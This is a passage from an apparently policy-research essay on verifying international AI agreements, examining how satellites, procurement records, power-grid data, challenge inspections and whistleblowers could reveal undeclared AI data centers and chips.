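Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity by counting its cooling units, but only roughly. For Colossus, Epoch AI's method gives 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure is 300. Ten thousand extra H100s would need about 13 megawatts, far too little for this method to detect.

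Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Its guide mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The converted factory in the earlier example would need only 24 to 38 megawatts, depending on its chips, and because the building already existed, there might be little construction to see.

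Thermal images could help with finished buildings, since they show whether equipment is running. The satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the mine's cooling systems and substations. Each pixel is 3.5 meters across, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill about 160 pixels. But bitcoin machines, AI chips and many industrial machines all turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A warm roof would therefore be a reason to look more closely at a suspicious building, but it would not prove what is inside. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal detection of data centers as a subject for future research.

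*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites could probably track the construction of a large underwater data center but would have much more trouble detecting a finished one. It also concludes that such sites are impractical for now because they need hands-on repairs.

### Documents and purchases

People often find data centers through written records. Epoch AI searches permits and other documents when published images don't show where a site is. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a similar effort to track American projects before they open. Many of these projects operate under obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible.

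Purchasing records can also provide leads. The online essay *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* mentions a tool that a group in Ukraine built to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing power. An order for large chillers and transformers from a buyer with no known data center would be worth asking about. But public procurement records cover only public buyers. To trace purchases by private companies, investigators would need suppliers to cooperate voluntarily or a law requiring them to.

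Searches like these can't show how many sites they miss. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it had located 46 percent of the world's AI computing power by December 2026, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. But most of the owners weren't trying to hide their sites, so these results are weak evidence that it could find sites whose owners were hiding them.

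### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Researchers estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers as small as about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes sites above that size as "readily detectable via satellite" and cites Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers.

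Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. It could also be above 10 megawatts if the smallest site it recognized was much larger.

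The perfect score above 10 megawatts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If the program recognized 10 out of 10, its true success rate could be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 out of 30, it could be as low as 90 percent. The score also doesn't show how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5,900 false leads.

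Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they give a physical reason to expect a detection limit near 10 megawatts. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of tall towers beside it is unusual enough to notice.

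This argument doesn't cover every design, since air-cooled data centers don't need cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some of Amazon's buildings may show no clear signs of cooling. Ten megawatts seems a reasonable estimate for a data center built openly and in the usual way, but it is closer to a guess for a converted factory.

A 10-megawatt site can also hold more computing power as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for computing hardware, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, and the converted factory would need only 13 megawatts.

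### How detection fails as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten define the *enforcement breaking point* as the threshold, in FLOP or an equivalent unit, at which a policy is no longer effective. For detection, they compare sites of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, with and without an active effort to conceal them.

| Method | What it requires | Site concealed? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
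|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No cooperation | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | No cooperation | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Planes and drones | Access to airspace | No | Works | Works | Partly | Fails |
| Planes and drones | Access to airspace | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity monitoring | Help from power companies | No | Works | Partly | Partly | Fails |
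| Electricity monitoring | Help from power companies | Yes | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These ratings are judgments based on building statistics and manufacturers' designs, checked against Clymer's results. Nobody has tested them by trying to find hidden data centers.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Planes and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but these pictures also show only the outside.

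Electricity use also becomes less distinctive. A power company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, bitcoin mines and large hospitals can have one too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, most of them with no connection to AI.

They conclude that investigators can find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents but can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The converted factory, with 30,000, falls within that range. Combining methods should improve the odds of detection, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power.

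### Training across many sites

Small sites would matter less if each had to train its own model. In conventional training, all the chips work from the same version of the model. After each batch of data, they combine their calculated adjustments and start the next batch from the updated version. This requires exchanging so much data that developers prefer to keep the chips in one building.

Distributed training reduces this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method proposed in 2023, each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange and combine their changes before they continue. Clark (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across sites with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. He also pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI development by monitoring large data centers.

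Keeping a full copy at every site has a price. If sites stay within the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty, they have to use a smaller model and train it for longer to reach the same performance. Using a modified version of a simulator by Robi Rahman, Parshall estimated how many 16-chip sites a two-year training run would require:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Sites without a memory limit | Sites within the treaty's memory limit |
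|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 15 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 298 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 33,838 |

For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The memory limit hardly affects the smallest run but makes the largest one impractical with sites this small. With 128 chips at each site, the largest run would need only 193 sites, even within the limit. These numbers are uncertain because nobody has published how much efficiency distributed training loses at the scale of the largest models.

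### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips because training can be distributed across data centers. They imagine a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers. Each has 5,000 chips and draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the satellite limit, and they don't consider electricity use a good clue at that scale. Even if the split made training 30 percent more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. The operator of the converted factory could divide its 30,000 H100-equivalents among six such sites.

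They also argue that an AI agreement is meant to control chips, while most data centers have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use when they wrote. A rule requiring states to open every data center above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of them, including some that run secret government networks. The chip supply chain is much narrower, with fewer than 20 factories making the relevant chips.

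Scher and Thiergart recommend both looking for data centers and tracking chips. They prefer tracking chips mainly for agreements between states that don't trust each other. For a domestic law, where a company has to hide from its own government, they think looking for data centers may be enough.

Chip tracking does little to reveal older chips that an owner left out of the first inventory, so someone would still have to find the building that holds them.

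### Searching the power grid for small sites

In a November 2026 study, Parshall examines how well the United States could search its own grid for sites with as few as 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave undeclared. Parshall challenges the idea that small sites use too little power to find.

An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but rarely draws more than about 80 percent of that, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. A site with 16 chips would therefore need about 16 kilowatts for its servers. Cooling adds roughly 60 percent, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts, day and night. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so a household meter at such a site would record about as much electricity as 20 homes use.

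The remaining candidates are commercial buildings. Parshall used a federal survey to estimate that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Power use alone therefore narrows the search to 16 percent of them, which is far too many to inspect.

Parshall narrows the search further with the load factor, which is a customer's average power use divided by its peak. An office that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical. Chips that train a model around the clock have a load factor close to 1. Parshall counted the buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. There were 6 in a set of 796 buildings with real meter readings, and only about 7 or 8 out of 492,000 in a government model of the national building stock.

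The two results are far apart. If the share from the real readings held for all 492,000 buildings, there would be about 3,700 to inspect, but inspectors could probably manage even that many. Most of the readings come from campuses and very few from industry, where steady loads are more common. Both counts also leave out buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, which is a bigger gap in the evidence because a 16-chip site with its own meter would fall in that range.

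About 85 percent of American commercial meters already record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough to calculate a load factor. Utilities have also screened for loads much smaller than a data center's. According to court filings that Parshall cites, Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of homes that averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and so might be cannabis farms. The program led to a lawsuit. Parshall notes that collecting such data raises privacy concerns, though American law protects businesses less than homes.

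Faster measurements could reveal more, because chips tend to work hard and ease off together during training, so their power use can pulse every ten seconds or so. Parshall added recordings of real training jobs to measurements from two research campuses and could often detect the pulse, especially close to the building. Farther up the grid, other customers' loads tend to hide it. False alarms are an even bigger problem. The country has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighborhoods. If a detector on each line raised one false alarm a day, utilities would get 6 million a month.

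### When a larger customer masks the load

The load factor doesn't help much if the chips share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that uses less than a fifth of the electricity on its meter. To go unnoticed, a 16-chip site would then need a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and the United States has about 235,000 such hosts. Inspectors couldn't tell from electricity data which ones to visit, so they would have to choose at random.

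They don't need to find every site, because one would be enough to show that somebody is breaking the rules. Let

- N be the number of possible hosts
- S be the number of hidden sites in the training run
- k be the number of hosts that inspectors visit
- g be the chance of finding at least one site

Each site escapes a visit with probability 1 − k/N, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − k/N)ˢ. Setting this equal to 1 − g and solving for k gives

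k = N × (1 − (1 − g)^(1/S))

Inspectors would need about 5,300 visits to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of the 131 sites needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Parshall spreads these visits over two years, the longest such a run could last and still be worthwhile if the agreement slowed AI progress. The table shows visits per year for different runs, with the number of hidden sites in parentheses. Its figures are based on the assumptions that inspectors know how large the sites are and that the memory limit isn't a constraint.

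| Size of the run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 24,100 (13) | 8,200 (2) | 330 (1) |
| 10²⁶ | 2,650 (131) | 1,630 (18) | 330 (1) |
| 10²⁷ | 270 (1,313) | 180 (174) | 80 (12) |

The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government agency could make as many visits as any entry in the table requires. Bigger runs take fewer visits to catch because they need more sites. Bigger sites also take fewer visits, because few electricity customers use enough power to mask them. Only about fifty industrial plants in the country use enough to mask a single site with 20,000 H100s.

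The method is least effective against small runs. MIRI's draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold below the range of the table. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip sites could finish a run of that size in two years. The formula then gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as OSHA makes.

The other numbers are also optimistic. If inspectors didn't know how large the hidden sites were, they would need about 6,700 visits a year to catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 to catch one of 10²⁵. The table also assumes that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit the right building. If they recognized the chips only half the time, they would need twice as many visits in most cases.

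Parshall also tested the assumption that a site would stand out if it used more than a fifth of its host's electricity. A simple program flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20 percent and stayed up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the simulated sites it should have caught, which roughly doubles the number of random visits needed. If inspectors also succeeded only half the time, the number needed would rise about fourfold in total, to around 10,000 visits a year for a 10²⁶ FLOP run using 16-chip sites.

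The program also flagged 17 of 804 meters when no simulated chips had been added. At the same rate, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms among the 1.2 million American accounts large enough to include a 16-chip site. Visits to those customers would be in addition to the random visits. Better programs could reduce the number of false alarms, but nobody has measured by how much.

Even a successful visit would uncover only one of perhaps 131 sites. Training could continue at the others until investigators traced them, for instance through the first site's network connections. Inspectors would also need the right to enter all these buildings.

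### Power theft in British Columbia

Parshall's best precedent for finding small hidden loads is a campaign against cannabis growers in Canada. By the early 2010s, growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. Police records suggest that the lamps at a typical growing site used 20 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip site. From these figures, Parshall estimates that there were 3,000 to 4,800 growing sites, or 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling used much of the power.

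BC Hydro installed smart meters and analyzed the data for signs of electricity theft. It also compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with the total on customers' bills, using about 9,000 measuring points, most of them on equipment it already had. Any difference beyond normal losses suggested that someone was taking power without paying. The utility credits the whole program with reducing theft by more than 80 percent.

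The comparison between supply and bills probably explains only a small part of this success, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began to connect the measuring points to its theft program only in October 2014. The smart meters and earlier methods of analysis probably explain most of the success.

The case also differs from that of a hidden data center that pays for its power, because comparing supply with bills reveals only electricity that nobody has paid for. If the data center pays through its own meter or a larger customer's, its electricity appears in both supply and bills, and there is no difference to find. Nearly all the cases that Parshall collected, from several countries, involve theft or businesses on household rates. The utilities were losing money, so they had their own reason to look. They would not be losing money on a data center that pays the commercial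 rate, so a government would have to order the search.

BC Hydro's experience shows that a utility can search a whole province for loads of this size and act on what it finds, but not that it could find a customer who pays for its electricity.

### Who controls the meters?

Parshall leaves out electricity that never passes through the public grid, so more meters or better data would not help find sites that generate their own power. A large generator may be detectable in other ways, because gas turbines are big enough to count from above, as at Colossus, and power plants need fuel. But a 16-chip site needs only 26 kilowatts, and there is no comparable study of how often investigators would notice a generator that small.

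The study also assumes that the grid data have not been falsified. That is reasonable when a government searches its own territory for a data center hidden by a company or private group, which is the case Parshall has in mind. But a government that is hiding a data center can order its power companies to change the records, or refuse to share them. Foreign inspectors would then have to install their own meters or search without grid data.

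Scher and Thiergart are concerned with that kind of government. Parshall's results weaken their claim that electricity use is a poor clue in the case of a private violator with chips at many small sites, at least if the sites have their own meters. The results weaken it much less in the case of a state. Satellites work without the state's permission, but they can't reliably detect a site of 6 megawatts. Electricity data can reveal smaller sites, but a foreign government would have to get the data from the state it suspects.

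Each government could still search its own power grid for private violators, while other states tracked its chips and used satellites to look for large construction projects. The hardest case would be a state that already had enough unrecorded chips and kept them at sites of a few megawatts each. Other countries would be unlikely to find those sites through satellites or the power grid.

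## What could challenge inspections add?

Satellites, purchase records and electricity data can make a building look suspicious, but usually someone has to go inside to find out whether it holds AI chips. Baker compares the search for hidden nuclear sites to screening for a disease, in which doctors use a cheap test on many people, then a slower, more accurate one on the few who look ill. A challenge inspection is like the second test. Inspectors act on a specific suspicion and arrive at short notice at a place the state may never have declared.

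The chemical and nuclear treaties contain three rights of this kind. They differ a lot in who has to request the inspection and how easily the suspected state can refuse it, and these differences seem to have affected how often anyone uses the rights.

### Chemical challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under that member's control. The requesting state must say which violation it suspects and provide the information behind the suspicion. The Convention encourages but does not require it to ask the other state for an explanation first. If asked, the other state must provide one within ten days.

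The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council at the same time. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the council's members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable. The table applies this timetable to an undeclared site, assuming the accused state receives the minimum notice and then uses every delay the rules allow.

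| Hours after the state learns the location | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land at an agreed point of entry |
| 24 | The state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the edge of the site and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | Inspectors go inside |

Most of the delay comes from a possible dispute over the site's boundary, which can last 72 hours. Meanwhile, inspectors can check trucks that leave, but not people or their private cars.

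Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which means they negotiate with the state over which rooms they will enter and what they will do there. Staff can put away papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. If there are too many sensitive buildings to open, the state can ask the inspectors to choose a sample. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything still hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The final report goes to all member states and includes an assessment of how well the state cooperated.

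### Special inspections and North Korea

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection of nuclear activities when the state's reports and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, don't give it enough information to do its job. No one has to accuse the state of a violation first, and the IAEA doesn't need proof of one.

However, there is no fixed notice period, and the IAEA has to agree on access with the state. The two sides would also have to negotiate any protection for secrets. The state can therefore block the visit by refusing. The IAEA's Board of Governors can respond by calling the matter urgent and reporting the state to the UN Security Council, but it can't send inspectors in by force.

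The IAEA tried to use this procedure in North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium the year before, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that might hold waste from this work. As Scher and colleagues note, the IAEA acted on intelligence from a member state when it demanded a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program. It refused access in February and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

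North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The demand for an inspection had exposed the problem 13 years before the test. It did not get inspectors into the two places, and other governments could not agree on a response that stopped the program.

The IAEA has since been reluctant to use this power. It never formally demanded a special inspection in Syria, even after the government refused to let inspectors visit other sites suspected of links to Dair Alzour.

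### Complementary access

States that adopt the Additional Protocol accept a third kind of visit, called complementary access, which the IAEA again requests itself. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), the IAEA can request access to check for undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about the state's declaration. The state usually gets 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the IAEA can give less than two hours in exceptional circumstances. A summary by NNSA (2020), the American nuclear security agency, says the IAEA must give the state a chance to answer its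 questions and arrange managed access if the state requests it.

Inspectors have fewer rights at a place the state has not declared. Baker explains that at first they can only take environmental samples, such as dust. They can look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. The state may also say it can't provide access. It must then try without delay to satisfy the IAEA in some other way, perhaps at a neighboring location, but the Protocol sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

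The IAEA uses this right routinely. It carried out 183 complementary accesses in 2018, about 6 percent of its field verifications, and 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These totals include visits to mines, factories and other places that states had declared under the Protocol, so they overstate how often inspectors visited undeclared places.

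Inspections in Iran show that visits to undeclared places can help uncover a hidden program. According to an IAEA (2025) report, inspectors used complementary access at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and a place it calls "Marivan" in 2020. Iran kept them out of the last two for about seven months, despite the 24-hour rule. It also tried to clean up the locations, but the inspectors still found uranium particles. The IAEA concluded that all three had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

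### Why has nobody demanded a chemical challenge inspection?

Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as a chief inspector at the OPCW, calls challenge inspections the most significant part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet no state is publicly known to have demanded one between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and late 2026.

One possible explanation is deterrence. If inspectors can go anywhere within five days, a government may decide that a secret weapons plant isn't worth the risk. The right would then be working well even if nobody used it.

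Another explanation is that the political drawbacks are too great. The accuser has to publicly accuse another government and reveal some of what its own intelligence agencies know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state can claim innocence. If the Executive Council decides that the request was an abuse, it may consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. The accused state could also respond with a demand of its own.

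Deterrence can't explain why nobody demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, where other member states doubted the government's declaration enough to suspend some of its rights. If they would not demand an inspection of a state that had already used poison gas, a less obvious violator had little reason to expect one. Deterrence may still have worked elsewhere, but states that never built a secret plant leave no evidence of why they didn't.

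The IAEA's record also suggests that requests for access are less politically sensitive when they are common. The agency makes well over a hundred technical requests for complementary access a year, so a state can accept one without admitting that anyone suspects it. No challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the first would probably make headlines around the world, and it will be more dramatic the longer states wait.

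An AI agreement could avoid this problem by letting its agency visit some undeclared buildings every year, including a few that nobody particularly suspects. A visit based on secret intelligence would then look much like any other.

### How quickly could an operator empty a data center?

Inspecting at short notice matters more for chips than for uranium, because chips leave no particles behind. Suppose an operator has 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in one undeclared hall. At 72 chips to a rack, they fill about 1,390 racks, each weighing more than a tonne.

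There seem to be no published timings for emptying a hall like this, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a crew of four needs two hours to disconnect a rack's cables and cooling hoses and roll it onto a truck, fifty crews could remove 25 racks an hour and clear the hall in about 56 hours. That would take roughly 600 workers in three shifts and, at 15 racks per truck, more than 90 truckloads.

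The converted factory from the earlier examples would be much easier to clear. If its 30,000 H100-equivalents were all Blackwell chips, they would fill only about 180 racks. Ten crews could remove the racks in 12 truckloads over 36 hours.

| Time since notice | Corresponding rule | Racks gone from the large hall | Racks gone from the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Complementary access to a building at a site that inspectors are already visiting | 50 of 1,390 | 10 of 180 |
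| 24 hours | Complementary access anywhere else | 600 | 120 |
| 48 hours | Chemical inspectors reach the exits, at the latest | 1,200 | All |

Under the chemical rules, the operator of the large hall would have slightly too little time to remove the chips, but eight more crews would be enough to finish in time. The state must begin recording traffic after 24 hours, but if the state is hiding the chips, it will be recording its own trucks. A satellite might photograph the convoy if it passed over at the right moment and the sky was clear.

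The operator could not remove everything before inspectors arrived, because the power and cooling equipment would take far longer to remove than the racks. At the power rating of Nvidia's B200 servers, 100,000 chips draw about 180 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building would need a large substation, heavy electrical bars above the rows of racks, and probably a lot of batteries and backup generators. It would also need coolant pipes to each row, pumps and heat exchangers indoors, and large cooling units outside.

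Inspectors who found such a hall empty would have good evidence that it was built for AI chips. A smelter also uses a lot of power, but it doesn't need coolant connections for 1,390 racks. The operator's best excuse would be that the hall was new and still waiting for its chips. Inspectors could test this by asking the power company how much electricity the building had used. If it had drawn 180 megawatts for months, the excuse would be hard to believe.

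That evidence would be weaker at a small site. The factory's power supply might date from its previous use, and air-cooled servers would leave no coolant pipes. Even at the large hall, inspectors would have proof of a violation but not the chips.

An AI agreement needs to control a suspected site's exits early, which matters more than how soon inspectors get inside. If observers could reach the site within a few hours and check every truck leaving, the parties could spend several days arguing about access without giving the operator a chance to remove much.

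### What the AI proposals say

Proposals for AI agreements often mention challenge inspections but rarely give rules for them. Wasil and colleagues, for example, suggest short-notice inspections on the OPCW's model without setting a notice period, a quota or a standard of evidence. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is much more specific:

- **Trigger:** credible information about dangerous AI activities, from a member state or from the treaty agency's own analysis
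- **Approval:** a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China
- **Access:** within 24 hours of the council's decision, while officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site
- **Inspectors:** a team that both the accuser and the accused accept, from lists drawn up in advance
- **Quota:** at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory

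The search of departing vehicles improves on the chemical rules, which let people and private cars leave unchecked. Under those rules, someone could carry out a good number of chips in private cars. But the draft doesn't say how soon the officials must arrive. If they took 12 hours to reach the converted factory, the ten crews could already have removed 60 racks holding about 4,300 chips.

The approval rule is a bigger weakness. The MIRI draft requires consensus to start an inspection, so the United States could veto one in Nevada, and China could veto one in Inner Mongolia. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead excludes the accused state from the vote and requires a large majority to stop an inspection. Under the MIRI draft, an accused council member would also hear about the accusation during the debate, before the 24 hours began, so it would have more time to empty the site.

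Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they doubt that either country would join an agreement it couldn't control. They may be right, but challenge inspections would then work mainly against other countries. If the United States and China suspected each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which the draft encourages. They would also have to rely on each government's fear that using its veto would lead the other to leave the agreement.

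Governments could reduce this weakness without giving up the veto entirely. They could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that lets the accusing country keep the location secret until shortly before inspectors arrive, or give each side a few inspections a year that the other can't veto. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia set fixed annual quotas, which Baker puts at 10 to 28 inspections. But those inspectors visited only declared facilities, and the two countries relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones.

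A quota of 20 inspections also limits how many false alarms inspectors can check. Suppose investigators pick 20 suspicious buildings and inspectors recognize any hidden data center they enter. If an average of one suspicion in ten is correct, they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one hidden data center. If only one in fifty is correct, the chance falls to 33 percent. Electricity data alone could produce thousands of false alarms, so investigators would have to combine several kinds of evidence before using an inspection.

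The draft also doesn't define "credible", so a government could dismiss a satellite image or an anonymous tip as too weak. It doesn't say who decides where a site's boundary runs, a decision that takes up most of the timetable in the chemical weapons rules. Challenge inspections can't reach data centers in countries that haven't joined.

### Secrets, military sites and search warrants

Governments have long worried that inspectors would use a suspected violation as a pretext for spying. According to Baker, the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the nuclear arms talks of the early 1970s for this reason. To prevent such spying, the Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of the accusing state from the inspection team and forbids inspectors to keep irrelevant material.

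Managed access needs a different design for AI. A chemical inspector doesn't need to see what is on a computer, so the rules let staff cover the whole machine. In an AI inspection, a covered rack could be what the inspectors came to find, but they only have to establish what kind of hardware it is. Staff could switch off the screens, hide the labels and disconnect the storage, then open a few racks that the inspectors had chosen at random. The inspectors could look at the circuit boards without learning what the hardware had been calculating.

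Sites need time to cover their secrets before an inspection, but a dishonest site could use that time to remove chips. For example, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, says that under American rules for complementary access, the IAEA gives the government at least 24 hours' notice and the government warns the site as soon as possible. Staff then identify sensitive technology, and they can ask for a government advance team to help. Data centers could probably prepare faster because most of their secrets are inside the machines. Inspectors could also guard the exits while the staff prepared.

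Military sites are harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues warn that the information that proves a state's compliance may also make it more vulnerable. Inspectors looking for an undeclared computing hall on an air force base might also see radar equipment or war plans that have nothing to do with AI. Exempting bases would remove this risk but give governments that want to cheat a place to hide their chips. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive data centers that states have declared, but their rules on challenge inspections make no exception for military sites.

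Alterman recounts that in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, American officials and others called for inspections "anytime, anyplace" but settled for managed access. The 2015 agreement covered military sites, but settling a dispute over access could take up to 24 days. That delay may be acceptable for uranium, but ten crews could clear the converted factory in under two days.

Private owners may have legal rights that their government can't sign away. In the United States, the Constitution restricts searches of private property, and the U.S. Code provides for warrants for complementary access and lets the government limit that access. A judge might want to see the evidence behind a request for an inspection, which could be a secret tip from a foreign intelligence service. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to take constitutional limits on searches into account, but not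 to use those limits to conceal a violation.

Countries could deal with much of this before an emergency. A national law could make it illegal to keep a large group of AI chips without declaring it, which would give judges a clear basis for a warrant. It could also let police check the trucks leaving a suspected site while the court considered the case. Without such a law, a government could sincerely promise inspectors access within 24 hours and then find that it had no legal way to let them in.

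### When does a refusal count as evidence?

A state that hides chips has an obvious reason to refuse an inspection, but a state with nothing to hide may also refuse to protect military secrets, or out of pride. How much a refusal reveals depends on how much more often guilty states refuse than innocent ones. Let

- h be the probability, before the request, that the site is a hidden data center
- a be the probability that a guilty state refuses
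- b be the probability that an innocent state refuses

After a refusal, the probability that the site is a hidden data center is

h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

Suppose h is 10 percent and a guilty state refuses 80 percent of the time. If innocent states refuse 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to only 31 percent. If they refuse just 2 percent of the time, it rises to 82 percent.

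Good managed access can make a refusal more informative. When inspectors offer to wear blindfolds until they reach the computing hall, or to look through a doorway and count racks, an innocent state has fewer reasons to turn them away. A clear legal duty to admit inspectors and a short deadline also help, because they keep a state from presenting its refusal as a normal part of negotiations.

In nuclear safeguards, a refusal is already a serious matter. Baker explains that the IAEA can report a state to the Security Council when it can't verify compliance, as in North Korea, even without proof that the state has diverted material. In practice, though, the IAEA seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

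A refusal is harder to interpret when a country has reasons other than concealment to keep inspectors out. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA (2026) said that the agency's lack of access in Iran raised a proliferation concern. But a country that has recently been bombed has such reasons, and so would a government that feared an attack on its data centers.

A guilty state may also prefer to delay, agreeing to the inspection in principle but arguing about the boundary or the inspectors' nationalities until trucks have removed the evidence. An AI agreement could treat a missed deadline as a refusal, unless the state had let observers watch the exits from the start. An innocent state could easily accept the observers, since they would see nothing secret from outside the gate.

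## What could whistleblowers and staff interviews add?

The electricians who wired a converted factory and the technicians who filled it with servers would know it isn't an ordinary factory, even if it looks like one in a satellite image. If one of them gives inspectors the address, the inspectors can stop searching and ask to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs as a complement to remote detection when an operator is actively hiding a site.

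### Who would know?

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would have information about undeclared chips. The table applies their list to the converted factory with 30,000 H100-equivalents and adds what each group could report and might not know.

| Group | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | The address, the floor plan and a power supply of tens of megawatts | Which machines went in |
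| Suppliers' staff | Delivery addresses, models, quantities and often serial numbers | Whether the buyer moved the equipment elsewhere |
| Technicians and guards | The number of racks and type of chip, perhaps with photographs | What the chips compute |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | Invoices, leases and the real owner of a shell company | Whether the goods ever arrived |
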